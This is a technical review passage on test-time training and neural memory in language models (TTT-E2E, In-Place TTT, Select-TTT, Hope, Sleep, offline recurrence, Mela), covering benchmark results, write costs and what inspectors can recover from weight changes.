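A model with a single weight shows the effect. Let $\ell_1=\tfrac12(w-4)^2$, $\ell_2=\tfrac12(w-6)^2$ and $\eta=0.5$, and start at $w=0$. The write moves the weight to 2, where the slope of $\ell_2$ is $-4$. The second derivative of $\ell_1$ is 1, so the factor in brackets is 0.5 and the second chunk contributes $-2$ to the outer gradient. In ordinary training, which ignores the write, it would contribute $-6$. The starting weight needs less correction because the write itself moves the weight toward 6, where $\ell_2$ is lowest.

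For small steps, $\ell_2(W_1)$ is approximately $\ell_2(W_0)-\eta\,\nabla\ell_1(W_0)\cdot\nabla\ell_2(W_0)$. Outer training therefore also favours starting weights where the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning to predict one chunk helps predict the next.

To test how much the choice of inner loss matters, Tandon and colleagues started from a model whose layers use a key-value loss and changed it step by step into TTT-E2E. The models had 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens. Window attention without writes had a loss of 2.827, and adding key-value writes lowered it to 2.818. Reading with the key instead of a separate query, and with the weights from before the write, made almost no difference (2.819), which fits what Liu and colleagues found for LaCT. Replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss lowered the model's loss to 2.806. Updating fewer,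 larger layers barely changed the loss (2.805) but made the memory five times as large and halved the time needed to read a text.

### Loss and speed on long texts

The main comparison used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens and fine-tuned on books at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention, by about the same margin at every length. Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and the key-value TTT layer, each combined with window attention, fell further behind full attention as the texts grew, and their own loss rose beyond 32,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues attribute the rise to noisier fine-tuning, since each batch contained fewer texts at these lengths, and say these models gained too little from the longer context to make up for it.

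Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of the text. The lead already appears in the first 1,024 tokens, before any write, so it is not mainly a memory effect. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the text up to the next update, whereas fixed weights have to suit everything that might follow. Near the end of the text, the two models perform almost equally. The writes are still essential for that result, because window attention without them was the worst of all the designs at 128,000 tokens.

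*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), a paper on the consolidation method Sleep, examines TTT-E2E's gain early in the text, before any token has left the attention window. It argues that TTT-E2E's fixed loss and update rule may limit what it can learn from a few examples.

On an H100 graphics processor, TTT-E2E processed 128,000 tokens of input 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because the computation it needs per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Tandon and colleagues did not measure generation speed separately. Training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pre-training, took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, partly because the standard fast attention code can't compute gradients of gradients. At 128,000 tokens, training was 1.2 times as fast as with full attention.

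### Exact retrieval

A model can predict a book well without remembering each detail, so Tandon and colleagues also ran needle tests. The table shows the results for a number hidden in essays. The last row gives the calculated share of the text that fits in the attention window.

| Percentage found | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
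| Window attention, no writes | 100 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet with window attention | 100 | 43 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| TTT-E2E | 99 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Share of text in the window | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

TTT-E2E does no better than the same kind of model without writes, and both scores follow the last row closely. The model apparently finds the number when it is still in the window and almost never otherwise. Tandon and colleagues think this happens because compression discards details that look irrelevant.

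Compression may not be the whole explanation. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid in the ATLAS paper scored more than twice as high on this test at 16,000 tokens. The models and training differ, but the gap suggests that how a model is built and trained affects whether its memory learns to keep such details.

### In-Place TTT: adapting an existing model

TTT-E2E needs expensive training from the beginning. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted existing models by turning one matrix in some of their feed-forward layers into fast weights. In a modern feed-forward layer, two matrices turn the input $h_t$ into a long vector $z_t$, and a third projects it back to the original size:

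$$z_t=\phi(W_{\text{gate}}h_t)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h_t),\qquad o_t=W_{\text{down}}z_t .$$

The function $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinearity. In-Place TTT changes only $W_{\text{down}}$, in every sixth layer, with the additive rule:

$$W_{\text{down}}\leftarrow W_{\text{down}}+\eta\sum_{t\in\text{chunk}}v_tz_t^{\top}.$$

The existing activation $z_t$ serves as the key. The value $v_t$ is a learned mixture of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), including those of upcoming tokens. In the simplest case, it is the embedding of the next token. If the text says "slot 2", the write stores the embedding of "2" under the activation at "slot". When a later token produces a similar activation, the layer adds that embedding to its output, which makes "2" more likely. Feng and colleagues prove that this works under idealized conditions, in which only matching tokens have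 overlapping activations.

They continued training Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion tokens, with and without the writes. Both versions kept full attention. Up to 32,000 tokens, their average RULER scores differed by at most 1.5 points. At 64,000 tokens, the version with writes scored 78.7% and the version without them scored 74.3%. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 77.0% and 74.8%. The two versions also have different slow weights, so part of the gain could come from the altered training rather than from what the model writes at inference.

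The advantage has not appeared in every test. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) reported that In-Place TTT didn't improve on the released models at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens when trained with the same data and computation as their own method. Their method, which stores the next token's hidden state (its vector inside the same layer), gained 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models. However, they were testing a competing method, and they stopped at 32,000 tokens, where Feng and colleagues' gains begin to grow.

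### Select-TTT: writing according to the question

In-Place TTT writes every chunk with the same strength, whether or not the chunk will matter later. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, In-Place TTT answered 33.6% correctly, compared with 33.4% for the original model. The benchmark marks where each answer is, so they could vary the write strength separately for chunks with and without the answer. Strengthening the writes for chunks with the answer raised accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, and strengthening those for the other chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

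A deployed model doesn't know where the answer is, so Select-TTT estimates it from the question. It passes the hidden state at each position in a chunk through the model's output layer and computes the average negative log probability of the question's tokens. The chunk's score $s_i$ is the mean over the best tenth of its positions, and lower is better. With $T$ chunks, the write strength of chunk $i$ is multiplied by

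$$\lambda_i=\min\left(10,\;T\,\frac{e^{-s_i/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/0.1}}\right).$$

If three chunks score 5.0 and a fourth scores 4.9, the fourth gets a multiplier of 1.9 and the others get 0.7 each. Before the cap of 10 takes effect, the multipliers always average 1, so the rule redistributes the writing without increasing the total.

| Score (%) | Original model | In-Place TTT | Select-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
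| LongMemEval-S, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-4B | 27.2 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| LoCoMo, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.55 | 38.90 | 40.42 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-4B | 25.15 | 25.45 | 26.19 |

LoCoMo is another benchmark of questions about long conversations. The last two columns use the same trained weights, so comparing them shows the effect of selection most clearly. The gains are consistent but small. With 500 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 2 points, although comparing methods on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat. On Llama, the gains came mainly from questions about dates and about facts spread over several sessions, while accuracy fell on questions about facts that the user or the assistant had stated in a single session.

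The relevance estimate is also rough. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the highest-ranked chunk contained the answer for only 20% of the questions, compared with 9% for simple vector similarity. The largest multiplier therefore identifies the chunk the model wrote most strongly, but that chunk may not contain the answer. The same document also produces different weights for different questions, so an inspector who reruns it with another question will be examining a different memory from the one the user's question produced.

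### The weight difference as the object to inspect

The model file contains the starting weights $W_0$. An inspector who also has a copy of the current weights $W_t$ can subtract $W_0$ to get the exact change made during inference, $\Delta W=W_t-W_0$, but interpreting that change is much harder.

In TTT-E2E, each token adds an outer product $g\,a^{\top}$ to the gradient for a feed-forward matrix, where $a$ is the matrix's input at that token and $g$ is the slope of the chunk's loss with respect to the matrix's output there. The vector $g$ describes how the output should have changed to make the following tokens more likely. It mixes the errors on several later tokens, because attention in the blocks above passes information forward from this position. The outer product has the same form as a value stored under a key, but $g$ is an error signal rather than stored content, and no part of the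 model is trained to use $a$ as an address.

As with Gated DeltaNet's matrix, an inspector can't recover the individual contributions from their sum. To recover them in TTT-E2E, the inspector would need a log of the inputs and slopes.

The stored content also acts together with trained knowledge. In In-Place TTT, the two parts can still be separated at each layer, because

$$(W_0+\Delta W)z=W_0z+\Delta W z .$$

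An inspector could compute the second term at any token and compare it with the vectors that different words would have produced. The separation is only local, since earlier writes in lower layers have already affected $z$. TTT-E2E doesn't allow even this local separation, because it changes matrices on both sides of a nonlinearity.

The difference can also be too small for an ordinary saved copy to preserve. In their Qwen3-4B tests, Feng and colleagues capped the size of each chunk's write (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 0.00001. At 1,024 tokens per chunk, 128 writes cover about 131,000 tokens and could change a matrix of 25 million numbers by a root mean square of at most about 0.0000003 per entry. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would erase nearly all of a change this small. Inspectors should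 therefore save the accumulated writes separately, at higher precision.

The most direct measurements of $\Delta W$ are of its size and its effect on prediction. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) gave TTT-E2E models 8,000 tokens from a book and let them generate until the stream reached 128,000. One copy of each model kept the weight updates it made on generated text, and another discarded them. Keeping them raised the loss on real passages by 3.01 for the model labelled 125 million parameters, 6.00 for 760 million and 0.40 for 3 billion. An increase of 3.01 multiplies perplexity by about 20. Tandon and colleagues did not see this problem, but they generated only 8,000 tokens, and the damage builds up later.

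The size of the weight change predicted this damage poorly. In the smallest model, the relative change in the weights was 0.0086 when the model trained on its own output, 0.0139 when it trained on text from a frozen copy, and 0.0176 when it trained on real text. The smallest change did by far the most harm, and the largest improved prediction. An alarm set to go off at a certain amount of weight change would therefore have flagged the wrong model.

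Luo and colleagues also measured how much of the harm came from changes to the weights. They recorded a degraded stream and ran another copy of the smallest model on it, with and without writing to the weights. Reading alone raised the loss on real text by 1.61, because the bad text was still in attention, and writing added another 2.27. Resetting the weights every eight chunks removed most of the damage from self-training, but kept only 44% of the benefit of training on real text. Testing each proposed write on separate real text before keeping it worked better. It almost eliminated the average damage in the two smaller models, and nobody had to interpret the weights.

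These experiments measure how the weight difference $\Delta W$ affects prediction on average, but not which facts it contains. None of the studies trained a probe on $\Delta W$, copied it from one document's run into another's to see whether particular answers carried over, or checked whether safety training survives the updates. In the needle tests, TTT-E2E can't report a number once it has left the window, but the weights may still hold some trace of it. Researchers could test this by training a probe to predict the number from $\Delta W$ alone, using many texts that differ only in that number.

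## Hope, Sleep and Mela: moving short-term memory into slower weights

The memory states described so far normally last only until the next reset. If a user tells a model that the car is now in slot 3, that information is gone when the next conversation starts. Learning the starting value in outer training doesn't help, because that value reflects the training texts, not this user's conversation. *Nested Learning* compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

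### Catastrophic forgetting

Training the ordinary weights on the conversation and keeping the result is an obvious remedy, but it often damages what the model could already do, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The cause is the same kind of interference as in the two-key example, where writing to one key changed what the other returned. As with the chunks in TTT-E2E, a gradient step on new text lowers the loss on old text if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing directions. No later step repairs the damage unless the old text comes up in training again.

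Retraining a model on old and new text together avoids forgetting, but it takes too much compute to repeat often. Consolidation methods try to avoid forgetting with less compute.

### Hope: blocks with different update intervals

In a standard transformer, attention holds the current text and the feed-forward layers hold what the model learned in training. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* treats memory as a spectrum of modules that update at different rates, and presents Hope as a proof of concept. Hope replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks, $y_t=f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x_t)))$. Block $j$ collects gradients for $C_j$ tokens and then makes one write:

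$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta_j\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last }C_j\text{ tokens}}\nabla_{\theta_j}L_t .$$

For a language model, $L_t$ is the next-token loss, as in TTT-E2E. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never updates.

The developer smallhours19, in *HOPE*, documents a small independent version whose blocks write every one, two and four chunks. A chunk is 512 tokens, and each token is a single byte of text. This is the schedule for the first four chunks:

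| After token | Fast block | Middle block | Slow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | writes | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1,024 | writes | writes | unchanged |
| 1,536 | writes | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2,048 | writes | writes | writes |

A simplified example with one weight per block shows what the intervals do. Suppose the best value for the weight is 8, 6, 8 and 2 in the four chunks, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and that value. A fast block with a step size of 1 jumps to each value in turn and ends at 2, the best value for the latest chunk. A slow block that starts at 0 adds up the four gradients before it updates and, with a step size of ¼, moves to 6, the average of the best values for all four chunks.

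The slow block learns from the same text as the faster blocks, through its own gradient, using inputs that those blocks have already processed. Nothing in this schedule copies a fact from a fast block to a slow one.

*Nested Learning* argues that this slows forgetting because when a write erases something from one block, another block may still have it. Outer training connects the starting values of all the blocks, so the lost information could also return to the first block through that connection. This only works if another block stored the information. The protection is also weakest when all the blocks write at once, as they do after token 2,048. If each interval is a multiple of the next shorter one, this happens every time the slowest block writes.

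Hope also changes how the model addresses its memory. Titans computes the keys, values and gates with slow weights, whereas Hope computes them with small memories that change with the text. Only the query still comes from a fixed matrix. The same word can therefore get a different key later in a text, so interpreting a write requires the state of these smaller memories at the time of the write.

According to smallhours19, Google has released neither code nor weights for Hope. The independent version has 30.6 million parameters. In 40 trials, it predicted planted facts better than a control did, by 2.59 bits per byte at a distance of about 1,000 bytes and by 2.10 at 6,600 bytes. This shows that the model retains some information within a text, but not how much the chain contributes, because the model also contains a Titans-style memory. The training texts were only 2,048 bytes long, so the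 slow block first wrote at the end of each text, too late to improve any prediction in it.

### Sleep: copying before overwriting

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit copying step to Hope's chain. At set times the model stops taking in new text and goes through a two-phase sleep, made up of knowledge seeding and dreaming. One illustration in the paper uses blocks with intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

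Knowledge seeding happens just before a block writes. The model computes the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet. The current model, with its old weights, acts as the teacher. The student is a copy in which the block has its new weights and the next slower block has gained an expert, a small network made of two thin matrices. Training changes only this expert, until the student's output resembles the teacher's. The model then applies the new weights, switches on the expert, and clears any experts that earlier sleeps added to the faster block.

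The expert thus learns to make up for what the faster block is about to lose. The training signal is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,r(y)-\alpha\,D(\text{teacher}\,\Vert\,\text{student})\bigr],$$

where $y$ is text that the student generates. The term $D$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. The reward $r$ compares the student's continuation of a passage with the teacher's own continuation. Behrouz and colleagues added the reward because students trained only on the probabilities seemed to have the knowledge but made little use of it.

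The reward has one part for meaning and one for wording. If the teacher writes "The car is in slot 2" and the student writes "The car is in slot 3", one word in six differs, so the wording part is $1-\tfrac16\approx0.83$. The meaning part is 0 because the statements disagree. If the reward measured only wording, the student would earn most of it for a false answer.

In dreaming, the model generates several texts, called dreams, based on a passage in the context. While generating them, it also uses one randomly chosen expert at each layer to combine unrelated knowledge. It keeps the dreams that would change its weights most, along with a few random ones. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of itself on each dream it kept and checks whether the copy does better on a test. The model receives a reward for dreams that lead to an improvement, so it learns to generate more like them.

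Dreaming needs a test that measures improvement, and someone has to supply it, although the abstract says the method works "without human supervision". Whoever chooses the test questions therefore has considerable influence over what the model learns from dreaming.

### What Sleep's experiments measure

In the most informative experiment, the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages that are no longer in its context. Behrouz and colleagues compared Sleep with SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model on text it generates.

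| Percentage answered correctly | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Without selecting dreams by gradient | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Without the random expert | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, without which Sleep scores only about four points higher than the original model. Sleep's lead over SEAL is also small. The 200 passages come with 974 questions, so each score in that column has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

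The model learned all 200 passages in a single training run, not in 200 successive sleeps. So the experiment shows that information can move from a text into lasting weights, but not that the information survives many later rounds of learning.

Two other experiments do add material in sequence, using only the consolidation phase. In one, Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters sorted texts into a growing number of categories. Sleep was more accurate than plain Hope, in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It also outperformed InCA, which adds an external learner.

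In the other experiment, a model learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages it hadn't seen in training. When it learned them in sequence, in-context learning scores dropped almost to the original model's level. Ordinary fine-tuning did even worse on at least one language, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Sleep's scores improved with each added consolidation stage, and with three stages they nearly matched its scores from learning each language alone. This experiment is the best evidence that consolidation protects earlier learning, but it covers only two languages.

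Behrouz and colleagues tested the parts of knowledge seeding on mathematics contests, with a model of 8 billion parameters:

| Percentage correct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Without the imitation reward | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| Without the reward for meaning | 78.9 | 69.2 | 44.5 |
| Without new experts | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

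They conclude that every part helps, although removing the reward for meaning slightly raised one score. Each contest has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than any of these differences. The test also doesn't show whether the new experts keep new knowledge from overwriting old knowledge, which is their main purpose. Testing that would require repeating the language experiment without them.

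On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, Sleep scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%, or 32 and 29 successful dreams out of 40 (five for each of eight held-out puzzles). On BABILong, a version of Hope with Sleep was almost perfect at 10 million tokens, but only after fine-tuning for the benchmark.

### Repeated sleep

These experiments are all too short to show that the method lets language models "continuously integrate new facts", which is how Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) presents it.

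In the chain of three blocks, a fact is copied at most twice on its way to the slowest block, so copying errors don't build up with every sleep, but other problems could. If the three blocks have intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the slowest block receives a new expert every 5,000 steps, or 20 in 100,000 steps. No slower block can take over the contents of these experts, so the procedure that clears experts elsewhere doesn't apply. Behrouz and colleagues used five small extra networks in their experiments and didn't test what happens when a model needs more than it has. The slowest block's own weights also keep changing, and no slower block preserves what a write removes.

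Training on self-generated text is also risky, as Luo and colleagues found with TTT-E2E. Behrouz and colleagues cite similar failures in repeated self-distillation, including performance drops of up to 40% on unfamiliar problems. They argue that consolidating before dreaming reduces this risk, but they report no experiment with a long series of sleeps.

### Offline recurrence: several passes before the text is gone

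*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) has a similar title but uses the word "sleep" for a different method. Its models are hybrids whose attention cache holds a limited number of tokens. When the cache is full, the model runs over the same tokens $N$ times before clearing it. Each pass starts from the vectors the previous pass produced and updates the fast weights in layers such as Gated DeltaNet. After the last pass, the model discards the vectors and keeps only the fast weights. When it later answers, it makes a single ordinary pass.

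The extra passes give the model time to work on the text as well as store it. Lee and colleagues separated calculation from storage with Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of bits based on each bit's value and those of its two neighbours. The model read four rows of 24 bits, with the cache cleared after each, and then had to give the first bit of every row after 32 updates. The amount of text to store doesn't depend on the number of updates, so any difficulty added by more updates comes from the calculation.

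After nearly 5 billion training tokens, the model with one pass got about 10% of the answers exactly right, compared with 6% for guessing all four bits. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four passes to over 30%. In a task that required following links between up to 75 items, only the model with four passes began to make progress on chains of 16 links.

The method also helped pretrained models with arithmetic word problems full of irrelevant detail. Four passes raised the accuracy of Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, from 41.9% to 61.5% on six-step problems with a cache of 2,000 tokens. With a sliding window of 512 tokens, accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 59.6% to 90.5%. The question came before the text in these tests, so the model could use it to select which details to keep, which isn't possible when a user asks about a document the model has already read.

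These comparisons match the number of training tokens but not the amount of computation, which grows with the number of passes. They show that extra computation before clearing the cache helps, but not that this is the best way to use it.

Offline recurrence also affects what an inspector should look for. In the Rule 110 task, the model could compute each one-bit answer in advance and store it instead of the 24-bit row. A probe trained to recover the row might then fail, even though the memory contains the answer.

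### Mela: fast and slow modules within one text

*Mela* (Chen, 2026) places a separate memory in front of a language decoder. This memory has two modules, each containing attention and a Titans-style memory network. The low-level module runs four times, then the high-level module runs once on the result, and the model repeats this cycle four times. The high-level module is "slow" only in that it runs less often. Unlike Hope's slow blocks, it doesn't wait longer between writes to keep information from further back.

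The memory compresses every 32 tokens into one vector. The decoder reads the text in chunks of 2,048 tokens, each preceded by 64 memory vectors, and can't attend to earlier chunks directly. Everything it uses from earlier chunks must therefore pass through the memory. Chen trained models with 400 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, in texts of about 4,000 tokens. Each training text therefore contained only two chunks. These are the perplexities for the largest models:

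| Text length | 1K | 4K | 8K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.27 | 9.53 | 12.71 | 597.37 |
| Mela | 9.08 | 9.20 | 9.91 | 11.85 |

The transformer's collapse is weak evidence about memory, because the transformer had no adjustment for texts longer than those in its training, while Mela's decoder never has to attend across more than one chunk. A transformer with a sliding attention window would be a fairer baseline. Mela's perplexity also rises beyond 4,000 tokens, whereas it would have fallen if Mela had made good use of the additional text.

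A 1,000-token text fits into one chunk, so Mela's lead at that length can't come from remembering earlier chunks. The additional computation in the memory modules might explain it. A leak is also possible, because the memory vectors come from the text itself. If a chunk's vectors encoded its own tokens, the decoder would receive information about words it still has to predict. Chen describes the vectors as compressing the preceding context but doesn't explain how the model leaves out the current chunk. Others can check this in the public code.

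Removing the neural memory, a more direct test, raised perplexity from 16.30 to 16.73. Chen ran these smaller comparisons with 400-million-parameter models trained on 1 billion tokens. This difference deserves little weight because results for the same default design vary much more. In two other comparisons, that design had perplexities of 18.00 and 13.59 at 4,000 tokens, a gap about ten times as large as the effect of removing the memory.

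Chen interprets the low-level module as storing details and the high-level module as storing the gist, following a theory that human memories become more abstract as they consolidate. As evidence, Chen reports that extra depth in the low-level module helps most with short texts, while extra depth in the high-level module generally helps more with long ones. Chen didn't decode either module to check what it stores.

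### What survives a reset

All the methods move information into a slower or more compact store, but only some are designed to keep it beyond the current text.

| Method | What survives a reset | What determines what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Changes to any blocks that the reset leaves alone | Update intervals and the next-token loss |
| Sleep | New experts and changed weights in the slower blocks | The model's own samples, the rewards and the test used in dreaming |
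| Offline recurrence | Nothing | A way of writing learned in outer training |
| Mela | Nothing | The error on keys and values, with gates learned in outer training |

How long a block in Hope keeps its changes depends on the version. *Nested Learning* describes one version in which each block returns to its starting value once the next slower block completes its interval. In the schedule above, the fast block would reset after every two writes. In the other versions, a block can keep its changes for as long as the software stores them.

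Lee and colleagues set the fast weights to zero at the start of every sequence, so their method keeps information after the attention cache is cleared, but not across sequences. Mela also has no step that carries its memory into the next text.

Sleep leaves the most lasting changes, so approval and rollback matter more for it than for a memory that the next reset will clear. Each new expert is a separate set of weights, and an inspector could switch it off to see which answers change. Switching it off wouldn't restore the model from before the sleep, because the faster block's weights have also changed by then.

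None of these methods keeps the original text, and none of the papers tests whether someone could reconstruct it from the weights. With a record of the text and the starting weights, an inspector could in principle recompute the memory in Hope, Mela or offline recurrence. For Sleep, the record would also have to include everything the model generated during its sleep phase and every random choice of expert, because these could leave two identical models with different lasting weights after processing the same text.

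## What writes cost, and why most models write in chunks

Consolidation runs only occasionally, but an ordinary write can happen at every token, in every head of every memory layer. A single write needs little arithmetic. Writes slow training because they are made one after another, and they slow generation because the GPU has to move the whole memory state between its main memory and its processing units. Most remedies change what the memory stores, so they matter to people inspecting the memory as well as to engineers.

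### The work in one write

A 128 by 128 matrix in a Gated DeltaNet head has 16,384 entries. A write multiplies every entry by the decay gate, reads the matrix at the new key and adds an outer product. Each step takes one multiplication per entry, for a total of 49,152, and reading the result with the query takes another 16,384. At 32 bits per number, the matrix occupies 65,536 bytes. The GPU has to fetch the whole matrix and store it again, which moves 131,072 bytes.

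Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA*, counted the operations and data movement for a layer like those in Qwen3-Next, with 32 such heads. Processing one token takes about 4.2 million operations, counting additions, and moves about 4.2 MB, so the layer does roughly one operation per byte moved. An H100 graphics processor can do about 25 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. At its rated speeds, it would spend about 2 microseconds moving the state and less than 0.1 microseconds on the arithmetic.

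A program that follows the update rule literally goes through the matrix three times, to read it at the key, update it and read it at the query. Gupta and colleagues save one pass by rearranging the last read. If $u_t=\beta_t(v_t-\alpha_tW_{t-1}k_t)$ is the correction that the write stores, then

$$W_tq_t=\alpha_tW_{t-1}q_t+(k_t\cdot q_t)\,u_t ,$$

so the layer can do both reads on the old matrix in the same pass, with an identical result.

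Writing to a deep memory takes more computation. With keys of 128 numbers, TTT-MLP's two matrices have 131,072 entries in total. The forward pass on the key takes one multiplication per entry, and so do the outer products that update the matrices. Sending the error back through the second matrix takes another 65,536. The write therefore takes 327,680 multiplications, ten times as many as a delta-rule write without decay to a 128 by 128 matrix, for a memory eight times the size.

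The total size depends on the number of heads and layers. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) uses a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers, 8 heads per layer and a 256 by 256 matrix per head. The model's matrices hold 12.6 million numbers, or 50 MB at 32 bits each. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,304 memory heads in Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger hybrid. If its matrices are 128 by 128, as in Qwen3-Next, its state takes 151 MB. The table compares these sizes with the KV cache of the invented 32-layer transformer from the opening section.

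| Memory | After 1,000 tokens | After 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache, invented transformer | 131 MB | 13.1 GB |
| Matrices, 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet | 50 MB | 50 MB |
| Matrices, Qwen3.8-27B | 151 MB | 151 MB |

This comparison is rough because the models differ in size, and Qwen3.8-27B's attention layers also need a KV cache. Still, it shows that a fixed-size state isn't always smaller than a KV cache. The smaller state takes as much room as 384 tokens of the cache, and the larger one as much as 1,152. These sizes also determine how much storage is needed to save states for a later audit.

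### One write after another

A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, because every key and value in a layer depends only on that layer's inputs. But a neural memory's write at token 500 depends on the memory after token 499, which depends on the memory after token 498, and so on back to the first token. Heads and separate texts can still run in parallel, but each step gives the GPU only a small calculation, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep memories often use less than 5 to 10% of the hardware's peak speed, even when developers group tokens into small chunks.

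The usual remedy is the chunked writing of TTT-Linear and Titans, in which every gradient in a chunk comes from the memory state at its start. If the chunk begins after token $s$, the memory at a later token $t$ in the chunk is

$$W_t=W_s-\sum_{j=s+1}^{t}\eta_j\nabla\ell_j(W_s).$$

The gradients within a chunk don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute them together and add them up. A text of 32,768 tokens takes 2,048 steps with chunks of 16 tokens, and 16 steps with chunks of 2,048.

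The drawback, as in Titans, is that a fact repeated within a chunk is written in full each time. If a text states twice in one chunk that the key $(1,0)$ has the value 10, and the matrix memory starts empty with a write strength of 1, both writes use an error of 10. The memory then returns 20, whereas token-by-token writing would give 10. If the second statement changes the value to 20, the memory returns 30. Within a chunk, the delta rule adds values together as the additive rule does, and it can't correct them until the next chunk begins.

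Small step sizes limit this error. With a step size of 0.1, the repeated fact gives 2.0 with chunking and 1.9 without it. But small steps also store less of each fact.

Li and colleagues tested Titans models with 150 million parameters and found an average perplexity of 25.07 with 8-token chunks and 27.13 with 256-token chunks. However, training to a set loss took 19.5 hours with 8-token chunks, compared with 3.7 hours with 128-token chunks.

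However, using smaller chunks after training can make a model worse. A Titans model with 550 million parameters, trained with chunks of 64, predicted text best when it also used chunks of 64 during inference. Smaller chunks worsened its predictions, even though they follow the update rule more closely. Outer training had evidently fitted the slow weights to the approximation that chunks of 64 produce. Recomputing such a memory for inspection therefore requires the original chunk boundaries, since different ones produce a different memory from the same text.

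### Where the parallel form is exact

The delta rule doesn't need this approximation. Starting from $W_0$, the memory before token $i$ is $W_0$ plus the earlier corrections. Without decay, the correction at token $i$ is therefore

$$u_i=\beta_i\Bigl(v_i-W_0k_i-\sum_{j<i}u_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)\Bigr).$$

The reads $W_0k_i$ and the dot products between keys don't depend on any write in the chunk, so the GPU can calculate all of them with large matrix multiplications. It then only has to solve a small system of equations in which each correction depends on the earlier ones. In the two-key example, with an empty starting memory, the corrections are $u_1=10$ and $u_2=5-10\cdot0.6=-1$. Adding $10\cdot(1,0)$ and $-1\cdot(0.6,0.8)$ gives $(9.4,-0.8)$, as before. Decay only multiplies terms in these calculations by known factors.

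In Gated DeltaNet, the chunk size affects speed but not the result, apart from rounding, because the update is linear in the memory. TTT-MLP and Titans with a deep memory have a nonlinear step, and TTT-Linear has LayerNorm, so their gradients depend on the current weights in a more complicated way. In TTT layers and Titans, the chunk size also changes what the model writes to memory.

Even with the exact method, an inspector can't copy the memory at every position. Haller, Laitenberger and Akbik (2026) note in *PACE* that the program never forms the matrices for positions inside a chunk, which usually covers 64 to 1,024 tokens. To see the memory after a particular word inside a chunk, an inspector has to recompute it.

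### Large chunks, two-stage training and repeated refinement

LaCT mostly gives up token-by-token writing. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads each chunk with the memory left by the previous one, adds up the gradients of all the chunk's tokens, and writes once at the end. In the paper's language models, a chunk has 4,096 tokens, so a text of 32,768 tokens needs at most eight large writes. This suits a GPU well, but as in TTT-E2E, attention has to supply information from the current chunk. The attention window here is also 4,096 tokens.

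*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 340-million-parameter LaCT model trained without that attention window had a perplexity of 463 on WikiText, compared with 26.57 for Gated DeltaNet. This is not a fair test of LaCT as designed, but it shows how much LaCT depends on the window.

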